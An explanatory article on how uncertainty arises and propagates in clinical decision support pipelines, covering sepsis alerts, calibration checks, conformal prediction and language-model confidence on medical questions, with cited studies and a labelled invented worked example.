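# Uncertainty in clinical decision support: from model output to treatment decision, and what assurance standards require

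## What happens between a model's output and a treatment decision

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for a decision about care. Examples include a warning that two drugs interact and a score for a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack. The US federal office for health information technology (ONC) also counts order sets, documentation templates and reminders. According to ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, any such tool needs medical knowledge in a form computers can use, information about the individual patient, and a system that combines the two in time to be useful. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which of these functions fall outside the US legal definition of a medical device.

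Many newer tools use statistical models fitted to the records of past patients, and they output a probability. Between that probability and a treatment come perhaps another model, then a cut-off, an on-screen display, a clinician's judgment and often a colleague's review. The whole sequence, from patient data to the action taken, is the pipeline. The input to each step is uncertain, and the output can look much more certain than it is.

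### One pipeline, stage by stage

In November 2018 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using a system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department. Sepsis is the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the system in enough detail to follow a patient through it.

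The first step is to capture the patient's condition in the electronic record as vital signs, laboratory results, drugs given and earlier illnesses. Nurses verify the data, and Sepsis Watch pulls new entries every five minutes. Readings arrive irregularly, and some never arrive.

The original design then used two models. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a spread of plausible curves through scattered measurements, turned the irregular readings into sampled values for each hour. A recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences, combined those values with the patient's fixed characteristics to estimate the risk of sepsis between 0 and 1. The first live version left out the Gaussian process. This saved engineering effort and barely reduced performance, a sensible trade by the team's own measure, but it also removed the component that represented uncertainty about unmeasured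 values.

A threshold then turns the risk into a category. Duke's team considered predictive value and staffing when setting it, and agreed that up to four high-risk alerts an hour was the right volume for one nurse. A separate rule identifies patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. The display shows every patient as a card, coloured black for those who meet the criteria, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*).

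A rapid response nurse, who monitors the department remotely, acts on the card first. The nurse reads the chart and phones the emergency physician about every black or red card. A patient moves to the treatment list only after the attending physician has reviewed the case and agreed. Emergency staff then order and carry out the tests and treatments, and the nurse tracks whether they happen on time. The nurse or the physician can mistakenly dismiss a correct alert. They can also follow a wrong one despite their own contrary evidence, which is one form of automation bias.

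### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some uncertainty would remain however good the model was, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. This variation is called aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as having too few similar patients in the training data. More training cases reduce epistemic uncertainty, but as *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* points out, even an unlimited number would not reduce aleatory uncertainty.

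Whether two patients look alike, though, depends on what the record contains. Two patients with the same pulse and temperature may no longer look alike once a blood test result is added. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the old reference class problem. A person belongs to countless groups, each choice of predictors selects a different group, and the risk changes with the choice. A new measurement can therefore resolve uncertainty that no amount of extra training data would reduce.

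Uncertainty enters the pipeline before any model runs, because laboratories use different assay kits and hospitals define the same variable in different ways. *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* (Fan, 2025) identifies sensor drift in intensive care and differences between scanners as further sources.

Missing values are a substantial problem. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, studied QRISK, the tool British general practitioners use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Fewer than two in five patients in their data had a recorded cholesterol ratio. When a value is missing, the QRISK calculator substitutes the average for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, and uses that estimate exactly as it would a measurement.

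The labels are doubtful too. A sepsis model learns from past cases marked as sepsis or not, and Sandhu and colleagues note that the diagnosis has no gold standard. Researchers therefore often label cases by rule, from blood cultures, antibiotics and changes in organ function. Such rules can work well. In *Validation of a software application using electronic health records*, physicians who reviewed records at a Stockholm hospital confirmed 92% of the sepsis cases that one automated rule had found. Borderline patients are harder to label. For *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians review 50 sepsis alerts that had counted as false. Both agreed that in 31 of the 50 there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection when the alert fired. The two clinicians also co-wrote the study, and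 an outside panel might have found fewer such cases, but a patient whose alert counts as false can still need antibiotics.

A model trained on limited data is unstable, meaning that a different sample of the same size would have produced different risk estimates. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, fitted the same kind of model for death within 30 days of a heart attack twice, once on 40,830 patients and once on 500 of them. For one patient, the model fitted on 500 gave a risk of 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, which ranges from fairly safe to more likely than not to die. Instability is worst for people with unusual combinations of characteristics, because the training data include few people like them.

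Finally, a clinician's patients may differ from those in the training data. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested a sepsis alert built into a widely used record system at two county emergency departments in Houston. Most patients there were Hispanic or Black and many were poor, so they probably differed from the population the developers used to build the model. The developers had also used a different definition of sepsis.

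A shift of this kind tends to damage calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should have the event. Riley and colleagues show a breast cancer model for which the true figure among new patients given a 20% risk was somewhere between 25% and 45%. Because calibration is a property of groups, a model that gave every emergency patient the department's average risk of sepsis would be perfectly calibrated but would not help clinicians tell which patients were at higher risk.

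### An invented sepsis example

This example uses invented numbers so that the effect of each stage can be calculated exactly. An emergency department has 10,000 visits, and the patient has sepsis in 500 of them. A model flags some of the visits.

| Invented example | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

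The base rate is the share of all visits that are sepsis, here 5%. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags: 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone: 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, and it is the figure that matters to a clinician holding an alert. It comes to 400 of 1,350, or 29.6%. The same number follows from the three rates alone:

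(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.135 = 0.296

People often find this surprisingly low for a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The cause is the low base rate. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it nineteen to one, so the 10% of them who are wrongly flagged outnumber the 80% of sepsis patients who are correctly flagged. If the same invented model were used in a group in which 16.6% have sepsis, its predictive value would rise to 61%.

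The absence of an alert needs equally careful interpretation. Of the 8,650 unflagged patients, 98.8% are free of sepsis, but 95% of all patients were free of it to begin with.

Figures from real emergency departments are similar. Sepsis made up 6.5% of adult emergency visits at Duke and 3.7% of the 145,885 encounters that Ostermayer and colleagues examined in Houston. The Houston alert had a specificity of about 96% and fired in 7,183 encounters. In 31.4% of those, the patient had sepsis at some point in the hospital stay. This predictive value is close to the invented one, though sensitivity was only 41.5%. The predictive value of the same alerts drops to 7.6% if an alert is counted as correct only when sepsis began within the following six hours.

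### Knowing the average and doubting the case

Suppose the 10,000 invented visits were the model's validation study. The 95% confidence interval for the predictive value would run from about 27% to 32%. With a million visits, it would be roughly half a percentage point wide. This interval reflects performance uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a system's average accuracy. A larger study can reduce it as far as the budget allows.

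The larger study barely helps a physician who is looking at one flagged patient. About seven in ten flags are still wrong, and she can't tell from the interval whether this is one of them. This patient's own risk may also differ from 29.6%, which is an average over everyone the model flagged, from the barely suspicious to the plainly septic. Case-level uncertainty is how unsure the system is, or should be, about this one patient.

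QRISK is a real example. Pate and colleagues built a series of models on the records of 3.9 million patients, starting with the predictors in the version then in use and adding other plausible ones. The first model gave some women a risk between 9% and 10%, just under the 10% at which English guidelines offer a statin. The conventional confidence interval around their risk was narrow, 9.1% to 9.9% on average. Under the fullest model, the middle 95% of the same women had risks from 4.4% to 16.3%. A standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk rose only from 0.86 to 0.87, so comparing the models by that measure would not have revealed this spread. Part of the spread can be corrected, because its largest single cause was that the first model didn't account for a year-by-year decline in cardiovascular disease.

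Barreñada and colleagues took this exercise further, training 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the training sample, the modelling method, the handling of the data and the hospital that supplied it, then applied every model to the same 100 patients. With the method and hospital fixed and 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for one patient spanned 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When everything varied, the span was 0.39, and for a typical patient 11% of the models put the risk on the opposite side of the treatment threshold from the majority. Average discrimination, the ability to tell malignant from benign tumours, was about 0.93 out of 1 in both cases. Some of the models were poor, and a few were useless for decisions, so the 0.39 overstates the disagreement among models that a hospital would seriously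 consider.

Researchers disagree about what this means for practice. Barreñada and colleagues argue that benefit across a population is enough to justify using a model, even if an equally good model would have advised the opposite for some patients. Riley and colleagues want every model to indicate the uncertainty of its individual predictions, but accept that clinicians should not always pass this on to patients. The positions are compatible because they answer different questions. Whether a hospital should adopt a tool depends mainly on its average performance, but even a precise average doesn't establish how much a clinician should rely on one output, because that depends on the case.

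### What a stage can do to uncertainty

A stage can pass on its uncertainty by giving a range or a distribution along with its best guess, but few do. Riley and colleagues observe that most published models let a user calculate only a single figure, so the user doesn't see whatever the developers knew about its instability. *Leveraging Uncertainties in Medical Prediction Systems* (2026) attributes this problem to building models for isolated tasks, which ignores how the uncertainty of one step compounds in the next.

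New evidence can reduce uncertainty. Shashikumar and colleagues added a language model to an existing sepsis model at two emergency departments in San Diego. Scores above 0.75 triggered an alert directly. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, where the first model was least sure, the language model searched the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that mimic it. On past cases, positive predictive value rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.1%. The gain is credible because the notes held information that the first model had never received. Its size would not transfer directly to Houston, because predictive value depends on how common sepsis is, and 16.6% of the San Diego patients had it.

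Replacing a probability with a category label hides uncertainty without reducing it. In *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, patients with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.65 both count as "intermediate", so a clinician who receives only the label cannot tell them apart.

The last possibility is that a clinician counts the same evidence twice. A Duke physician told Sandhu and colleagues that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. This is one doctor's impression, but it is plausible because the model's inputs include things clinicians do when they already suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics. The doctor can then mistake a call prompted by their own suspicion for a second opinion.

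In the invented example, a flag is eight times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight, from 1:19 to 8:19, or a probability of 29.6%. A second, independent signal of the same strength would multiply the odds by eight again, to 64:19, or 77%. If the second signal only repeats the first, the probability stays at 29.6%, and a physician who takes it for confirmation will treat the patient as probably septic when the patient probably is not.

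## Estimating how uncertain one output is

The physician in the invented example knows that 29.6% of the model's flags are correct, but she has no estimate of how likely the flag on her patient is to be correct. The obvious candidate is the probability the model gives for that patient. A predicted risk of 0.50 indicates more uncertainty than one of 0.02, but only if predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so calibration needs to be checked first.

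### Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes

ADNEX is a published model that estimates, before surgery, how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) ran the standard checks on its predictions for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

The crudest check compares the expected number of cancers with the observed number. The 894 probabilities add up to about 353 expected cancers, and there were 23% more than that. The calibration intercept measures the same shortfall as the constant that must be added to every patient's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) to make the expected total match the observed one. The ideal value is 0, and ADNEX's was 0.81. Adding 0.81 multiplies the odds by about 2.25, which raises a predicted risk of 10% to 20% and one of 40%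 to 60%.

A model's average predicted risk can also be correct while its high and low predictions are wrong. The calibration slope, which comes from a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the model's log-odds, measures this. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated, as tends to happen when a model overfits its training data. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval that included 1, so its error was close to a uniform shift.

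A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, shows all of this. The analyst sorts patients by stated probability, splits them into perhaps ten groups, and plots each group's average stated probability against the share who had the disease. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The ADNEX curve ran almost entirely above it. Van Calster and colleagues treat the plot as the key tool because a model can overestimate in one range and underestimate in another, which a single summary number won't show.

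The most common summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, with each group weighted by its size. Large groups can therefore swamp small ones. Suppose, in the invented example, that the model gives every flagged patient a risk of 45% and every unflagged patient 1%. The true shares are 29.6% and 1.2%. The ECE is then

0.135 × 0.1537 + 0.865 × 0.0016 = 0.022

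The alerts are the outputs clinicians act on, and every one overstates the risk by half, even though an error of two percentage points looks excellent.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and good ranking and good calibration both lower the score. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. In the invented department, a useless model that gave everyone a 5% risk would score 0.0475. The overstating model scores 0.041, and the same model with corrected probabilities scores 0.038. Brier scores can rank models tested on the same patients, but a hospital can't judge from them whether any of the models is good enough.

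### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

ADNEX ranked the same 894 women very well. Its AUROC was 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour would have a higher score than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one 91% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when every probability is too low. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would appear to have a risk above 1%.

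Because the order of a model's probabilities is separate from their level, the level is also fairly easy to correct. Recalibration uses patients with known outcomes whom the model has not seen, and fits a curve from the model's probabilities to the observed frequencies. Logistic recalibration, which is closely related to Platt scaling in machine learning, fits an intercept and a slope. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number, which pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct more irregular errors but needs more data. None of these methods corrects the ranking, so a wrong prediction made with high confidence still ranks above a correct one made with low confidence.

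### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Even a calibrated probability does not show how much relevant evidence supports it. A model might output a risk of 30% whether it was trained on thousands of similar patients or none.

One way to estimate the uncertainty of an output is to train an ensemble, which is a set of models for the same task that differ in their random starting points or resampled data, and measure how much their answers for the patient vary. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single neural network, which takes less computation than training several. During training, dropout switches off random parts of the network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. If the software keeps dropout on at prediction time and runs the same patient through the network, say, 50 times, the spread of the answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty Estimation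 of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* (2024) classifies both as ensemble methods.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions mostly reflects epistemic uncertainty, and only the part on which its members' predictions can differ. Members trained on one hospital's data share the gaps in that data, so a single-hospital ensemble would have missed most of the spread that Barreñada and colleagues found in their ovarian study.

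### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers, rather than a better probability, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for the question "sepsis or not?"

1. Set aside n patients with known outcomes whom the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Score each one by how badly the model did: 1 minus the probability it gave to the true answer. A septic patient with a stated risk of 0.85 scores 0.15.
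3. Choose a tolerable error rate α, sort the scores from small to large, and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient, put into the set every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.70, any answer with a probability of at least 0.30 enters the set. A patient with a sepsis risk of 0.08 gets the set "no sepsis", one with a risk of 0.80 gets "sepsis", and one with a risk of 0.35 gets both. Getting both means that neither answer can be ruled out at this error rate, which is a natural reason to defer to a human. For a numerical output such as a predicted blood pressure, the score is the size of the error, and the threshold becomes the margin on either side of the prediction.

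The proof starts by ranking the new patient's score with the 99 others. If this patient comes from the same pool, the score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90. Whenever it is, the true answer is in the set. The argument requires exchangeability, which means the new patient must be no more likely than any calibration case to have an unusual score, but it doesn't require the model to be good or its probabilities to be calibrated. A second model that takes the first one's output as input needs its own guarantee.

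The guarantee is also only an average over possible calibration sets and over patients. With 99 calibration cases, a hospital's long-run coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, depending on which cases are in its set. The average over patients matters more, because overall coverage can meet the target while coverage in a minority is far below it. In the invented department, software that printed "no sepsis" for all 10,000 visits would be right for 9,500 of them. Its coverage would be 95%, above a 90% target, but zero among the 500 patients with sepsis. Similarly, if one patient in ten belongs to a group with 45% coverage and the rest have 95%, overall coverage is exactly 90%.

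Computing a separate threshold for each group closes this gap, but only for groups that someone has defined and that have enough calibration cases. At α = 0.1, a group with fewer than nine cases has no usable threshold, so the software has to include every possible answer.

A model can meet the coverage target and still give little help. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) reports this for two small open language models answering multiple-choice medical questions. Coverage came within 0.006 of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, error rate and probability type. At 90% coverage, the sets held on average 63% of the options for the better model, Qwen2.5-7B, in English, and 89% for the weaker model, Jais-adapted-7B, in Arabic. Sets picked at random would need to hold 90% of the options to reach the same coverage.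 A stronger model would give smaller sets, so set size is the figure to ask for once coverage meets the target.

### Venn-Abers intervals

A clinician may prefer a probability to a set. Venn-Abers prediction gives a probability interval. The software fits isotonic regression to the scores of the calibration cases and the new patient twice, once with her labelled as not having sepsis and once as having it. Each fit gives a probability for the new patient, and the two probabilities are the ends of the interval.

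Suppose the regression pools her with nine calibration patients who have similar scores, three of them septic. Counting her as free of sepsis gives p₀ = 3/10, or 0.30, and counting her as septic gives p₁ = 4/10, or 0.40. If she had 99 such neighbours, 33 of them septic, the interval would shrink from 0.30–0.40 to 0.33–0.34. Software that needs a single number can combine the two ends as p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which gives 0.36 for the wider interval.

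If the patient and the calibration patients are exchangeable, the end of the interval that matches her true condition is a calibrated probability, but nobody yet knows which end that is. A wide interval indicates that few calibration patients had scores like hers. Its width does not show whether those patients resembled her in anything other than score.

### Confidence in language models

A large language model answers in text, so researchers first have to extract a numerical confidence to calibrate. The most direct source is the model's probability distribution over possible next tokens (words or parts of words), which it uses to generate text one token at a time. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence.

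Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared stated confidence with token probability on 2,522 US medical licensing questions, using nine models from 2024 or earlier. Stated confidence was almost always above 80 out of 100, whether or not the answer was right. Its AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was between 0.51 and 0.70, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC with both methods.

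Token probabilities need correcting too. Mariya's Qwen model gave its answers a probability above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions and got about a third of those wrong. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.39 to 0.07. For Jais in Arabic, scaling brought the ECE down to 0.04, but only because it moved nearly every answer's confidence close to the model's average accuracy. The AUROC was 0.58, so the confidence scores were still little help in telling which answers to doubt.

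Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because the models' interfaces did not then expose token probabilities. A free-text diagnosis can also be worded in many ways, which splits the probability among the wordings. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, a score built from token probabilities separated correct from incorrect free-text diagnoses with an AUROC of only 0.67.

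Stated confidence has become better calibrated since 2024, at least on exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams. The ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. Gemini had the second-highest accuracy, about 90%, but one of the worst calibration errors. The subject mattered more than the model. Averaged over models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a single overall figure would have misled users in both fields. On general questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports similar values for the later Claude Opus 4.6 (0.069) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.086), but 0.344 for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

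These tests assume that the right answer is on the list and that the question is complete. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) took 500 MedMCQA questions and added warnings that details might be missing. Accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5, which was 82–84% accurate, was slightly underconfident, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were overconfident. The study also replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", which made it the only acceptable choice. Models differed widely in how often they chose it, and some kept picking wrong answers with high confidence. That failure is closer to clinical work than a wrong exam answer is, because the diagnoses a doctor considers may not include the right one.

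### Stated confidence about medical images

Results are worse with images. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models on questions about radiology images and measured confidence by sampling 20 answers. All eight were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, averaged 95% confidence but only 65% accuracy. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and rewording the prompt did not consistently help.

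Platt scaling cut the mid-sized models' average ECE for stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042, though the remaining error was 0.100 when measured over groups of equal size. The AUROC did not change, because Platt scaling does not change how answers are ranked by confidence. Improving it required new information, so Byun and colleagues added a check on whether the answer depended on the image, which raised the AUROC by about five points on average.

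In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea during training, showing models the same questions with the image blacked out or the wrong options swapped so that they would learn to base their stated confidence on the evidence. For MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, the average ECE over three test collections fell from 0.416 to 0.155. On the hardest collection, where the models answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, no method they tried separated right from wrong answers better than chance.

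Commercial models had similar trouble with photographs taken by patients. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from one to five. The ratings were too high and at most weakly related to how difficult the case was. Dolphin and Knowles used only 78 cases, which were harder than average, and judged the models by their agreement with dermatologists who often disagreed with one another. Still, the study gives clinics no support for trusting only the diagnoses rated five.

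### Asking the same question many times

If a model gives the same answer in all 20 runs, its output is presumably less uncertain than if the runs produce four different answers. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 94 quiz cases. It compared the confidence stated with the first answer, the share of 20 runs that gave the most common answer, and a combination that multiplies an answer's share by its average stated confidence. The table gives each measure's AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

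| Model | First stated confidence | Agreement over 20 runs | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Agreement clearly outperformed stated confidence only for Gemini. With 94 cases, most of the differences could be due to chance, and Han and colleagues tested the combination on the same cases they used to devise it, which favours it. Repetition is also slow. Twenty runs of GPT-5 took about half an hour per case, although ten gave nearly the same results.

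Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best-calibrated model in the study by Boie and colleagues, had an ECE of 0.060 on the exam questions but 0.340 for its first stated confidence on the ultrasound cases. GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.063 to 0.176. The prompts differed and small samples inflate ECE, but the gaps are so wide that a hospital can't assume a calibration figure from one task applies to another.

Counting agreement among free-text answers requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" should count as one answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and then measures how spread out they are across the groups.

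Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, applied a simple version of semantic entropy to 706 radiology questions. The model answers each question 15 times, and two answers join the same group if the model judges that each implies the other. If P is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −P log₁₀ P over all groups. It is 0 when all 15 answers agree and about 1.18 when all 15 differ. The researchers' stricter cut-off of 0.3 falls between a split of 12, 2 and 1 (entropy 0.27) and a split of 11, 2 and 2 (0.33).

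GPT-4o answered 51.7% of all the questions correctly and 76.3% of the 334 that passed this cut-off. Much of the gain came from dropping a hard type of question. In the larger of the two datasets, the filter kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan, where accuracy rose only from 82% to 84%. It kept just 11 of the 125 questions about what was abnormal, which matter more to a clinician, and GPT-4o got four of those right. For GPT-4.1, accuracy on the abnormality questions fell from 13% to 10% after filtering. The method detects inconsistent answers, so it misses mistakes that a model makes every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found the same weakness in the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, whose repeated answers to clinical problems agreed far more often than they were right.

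### When the hospital or the patients change

Recalibration, conformal sets and Venn-Abers intervals all rely on data from past cases, so they depend on new patients resembling old ones. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) tested what happens when they don't. He developed five models for chronic kidney disease on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, and then ran them on 97 patients from a Boston hospital. In the Vellore dataset, 62.5% of patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% of the Boston patients.

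| | Vellore test patients | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| ECE after recalibration | 0.00–0.02 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Coverage of conformal sets (target 0.90) | 0.80–0.98 | 0.21–0.25 |

The Boston figures are consistent with models that labelled almost every patient as diseased. Coverage then falls to the share of patients who have the disease, and the calibration error approaches the share who do not. The prediction sets made this easier to notice for some models than for others. One model returned an empty set for about half of the patients, which might have made a user suspicious. Another gave a single answer for 99% of them and was wrong about three times in four.

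The test was deliberately harsh, and Eniolade calls it a stress test rather than an external validation. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston data, so he filled them in with typical values from Vellore. No hospital should run a model with that many inputs missing, although QRISK also replaces missing inputs with typical values on a smaller scale.

ADNEX shows a milder and probably more common kind of failure. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the validation used 894 women from 2015 to 2019. The model still ranked these women well by risk, but its predicted risks matched their outcomes less closely overall. Recalibrating the model on their outcomes brought the calibration curve close to the diagonal, though Van Calster and colleagues tested the recalibrated model on the same women, which slightly overstates the improvement.

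Recalibration would not have made the kidney models useful. Their ranking was no better than chance, so recalibration could at best give every Boston patient a risk of about 24%, which would be right on average but would not show which patients were at higher risk. Similarly, a conformal threshold computed from Boston patients would restore 90% coverage by putting both answers into most of the sets. A hospital therefore needs outcomes from its own patients before it can trust any of these estimates, and needs new ones later because calibration drifts.

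Published studies seldom help with this. *Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers published in nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023. Of the papers on machine learning, 3.7% mentioned testing on outside data and 0.3% mentioned quantifying uncertainty. The true shares are somewhat higher because the search did not cover full texts. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends that developers test on data from later years, data from other sites and deliberately incomplete records before a clinical evaluation begins. The kidney and ovarian results suggest that this is about the minimum needed.

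## Passing uncertainty from one model to the next

A hospital may have a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate for every model it runs and still not know how uncertain the final recommendation is, because that also depends on what each model passes to the next. If a model passes on only its best guess, the next model's uncertainty estimate leaves out the uncertainty from all the earlier steps.

### From an uncertain kidney test to an uncertain dose

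Carboplatin is a chemotherapy drug that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Oncologists usually calculate its dose with the Calvert formula:

dose in mg = target AUC × (GFR + 25)

AUC here means the area under the curve of drug concentration over time, a measure of total exposure to the drug. It is unrelated to AUROC. GFR, the glomerular filtration rate, is the volume of fluid in millilitres that the kidneys filter each minute. For a target AUC of 5 and an estimated GFR of 60, the dose is 5 × (60 + 25) = 425 mg.

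Laboratories usually estimate GFR from a blood test instead of measuring it directly, so suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 12. First-order propagation multiplies this by the slope of the formula, which is how much the output changes when the input rises by one unit:

SD of output ≈ |slope| × SD of input

The slope here is 5, which gives 5 × 12 = 60 mg, so the dose is 425 ± 60 mg. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one patient in three with this result needs less than 365 mg or more than 485 mg to reach the target exposure.

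With two uncertain inputs x and y, it is the variances (squared standard deviations) that add up:

variance of output ≈ a² × var(x) + b² × var(y) + 2ab × cov(x, y)

Here a and b are the slopes for the two inputs, and the covariance in the last term measures how much their errors vary together. Developers can drop that term only if the errors are independent. One wrongly recorded body weight can distort both an estimated GFR and a weight-based dose, and a calculation without the covariance would then understate the uncertainty in the result.

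First-order propagation approximates every formula as a straight line. The Calvert formula is linear in GFR, so the 60 mg is exact, but the reverse calculation, from dose to exposure, is not linear. If the patient receives 425 mg, her exposure is 425 / (GFR + 25), and first-order propagation gives 5.0 ± 0.7. If her true GFR is two standard deviations below the estimate, her exposure is 7.0, and if it is two above, 3.9. The possible overdose is therefore nearly twice the possible underdose, but the ± 0.7 is the same in both directions.

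The approximation fails at a cut-off. Suppose the software labels kidney function "impaired" below a GFR of 50. A small change around an estimate of 60 does not alter the label, so the slope is zero. The formula therefore gives no uncertainty in the label, even though the true GFR has a 20% chance of being below 50.

Monte Carlo propagation avoids both problems. The software draws many plausible GFR values (for example, 10,000), runs each through the full calculation and reports the spread of the results. This works for curves, cut-offs and whole chains of models, but every downstream calculation has to run many times. Neither method corrects an error in the initial uncertainty estimate. If the GFR estimate really has a standard deviation of 20, the dose has a standard deviation of 100 mg, but both methods will still give 60 mg.

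### Whether to change a dose, and by how much

Many pipelines decide whether to act before they decide how much to do. Suppose a classifier gives the probability p that a patient needs a dose change, and a separate dose model predicts that the change, if needed, is 20 percentage points with a standard deviation of 5. If no change is needed, the right answer is 0. The law of total variance adds the average variance within the two outcomes to the variance between their averages:

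total variance = p × 5² + p(1 − p) × 20²

| Probability that a change is needed | Variance from the amount | Variance from the yes/no decision | Total SD, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 24.8 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 55% | 13.8 | 99.0 | 10.6 |

Used alone, the dose model gives a figure of 5 points for both patients. This is nearly right for the patient who almost certainly needs a change, but less than half the true figure for the patient whose need is in doubt.

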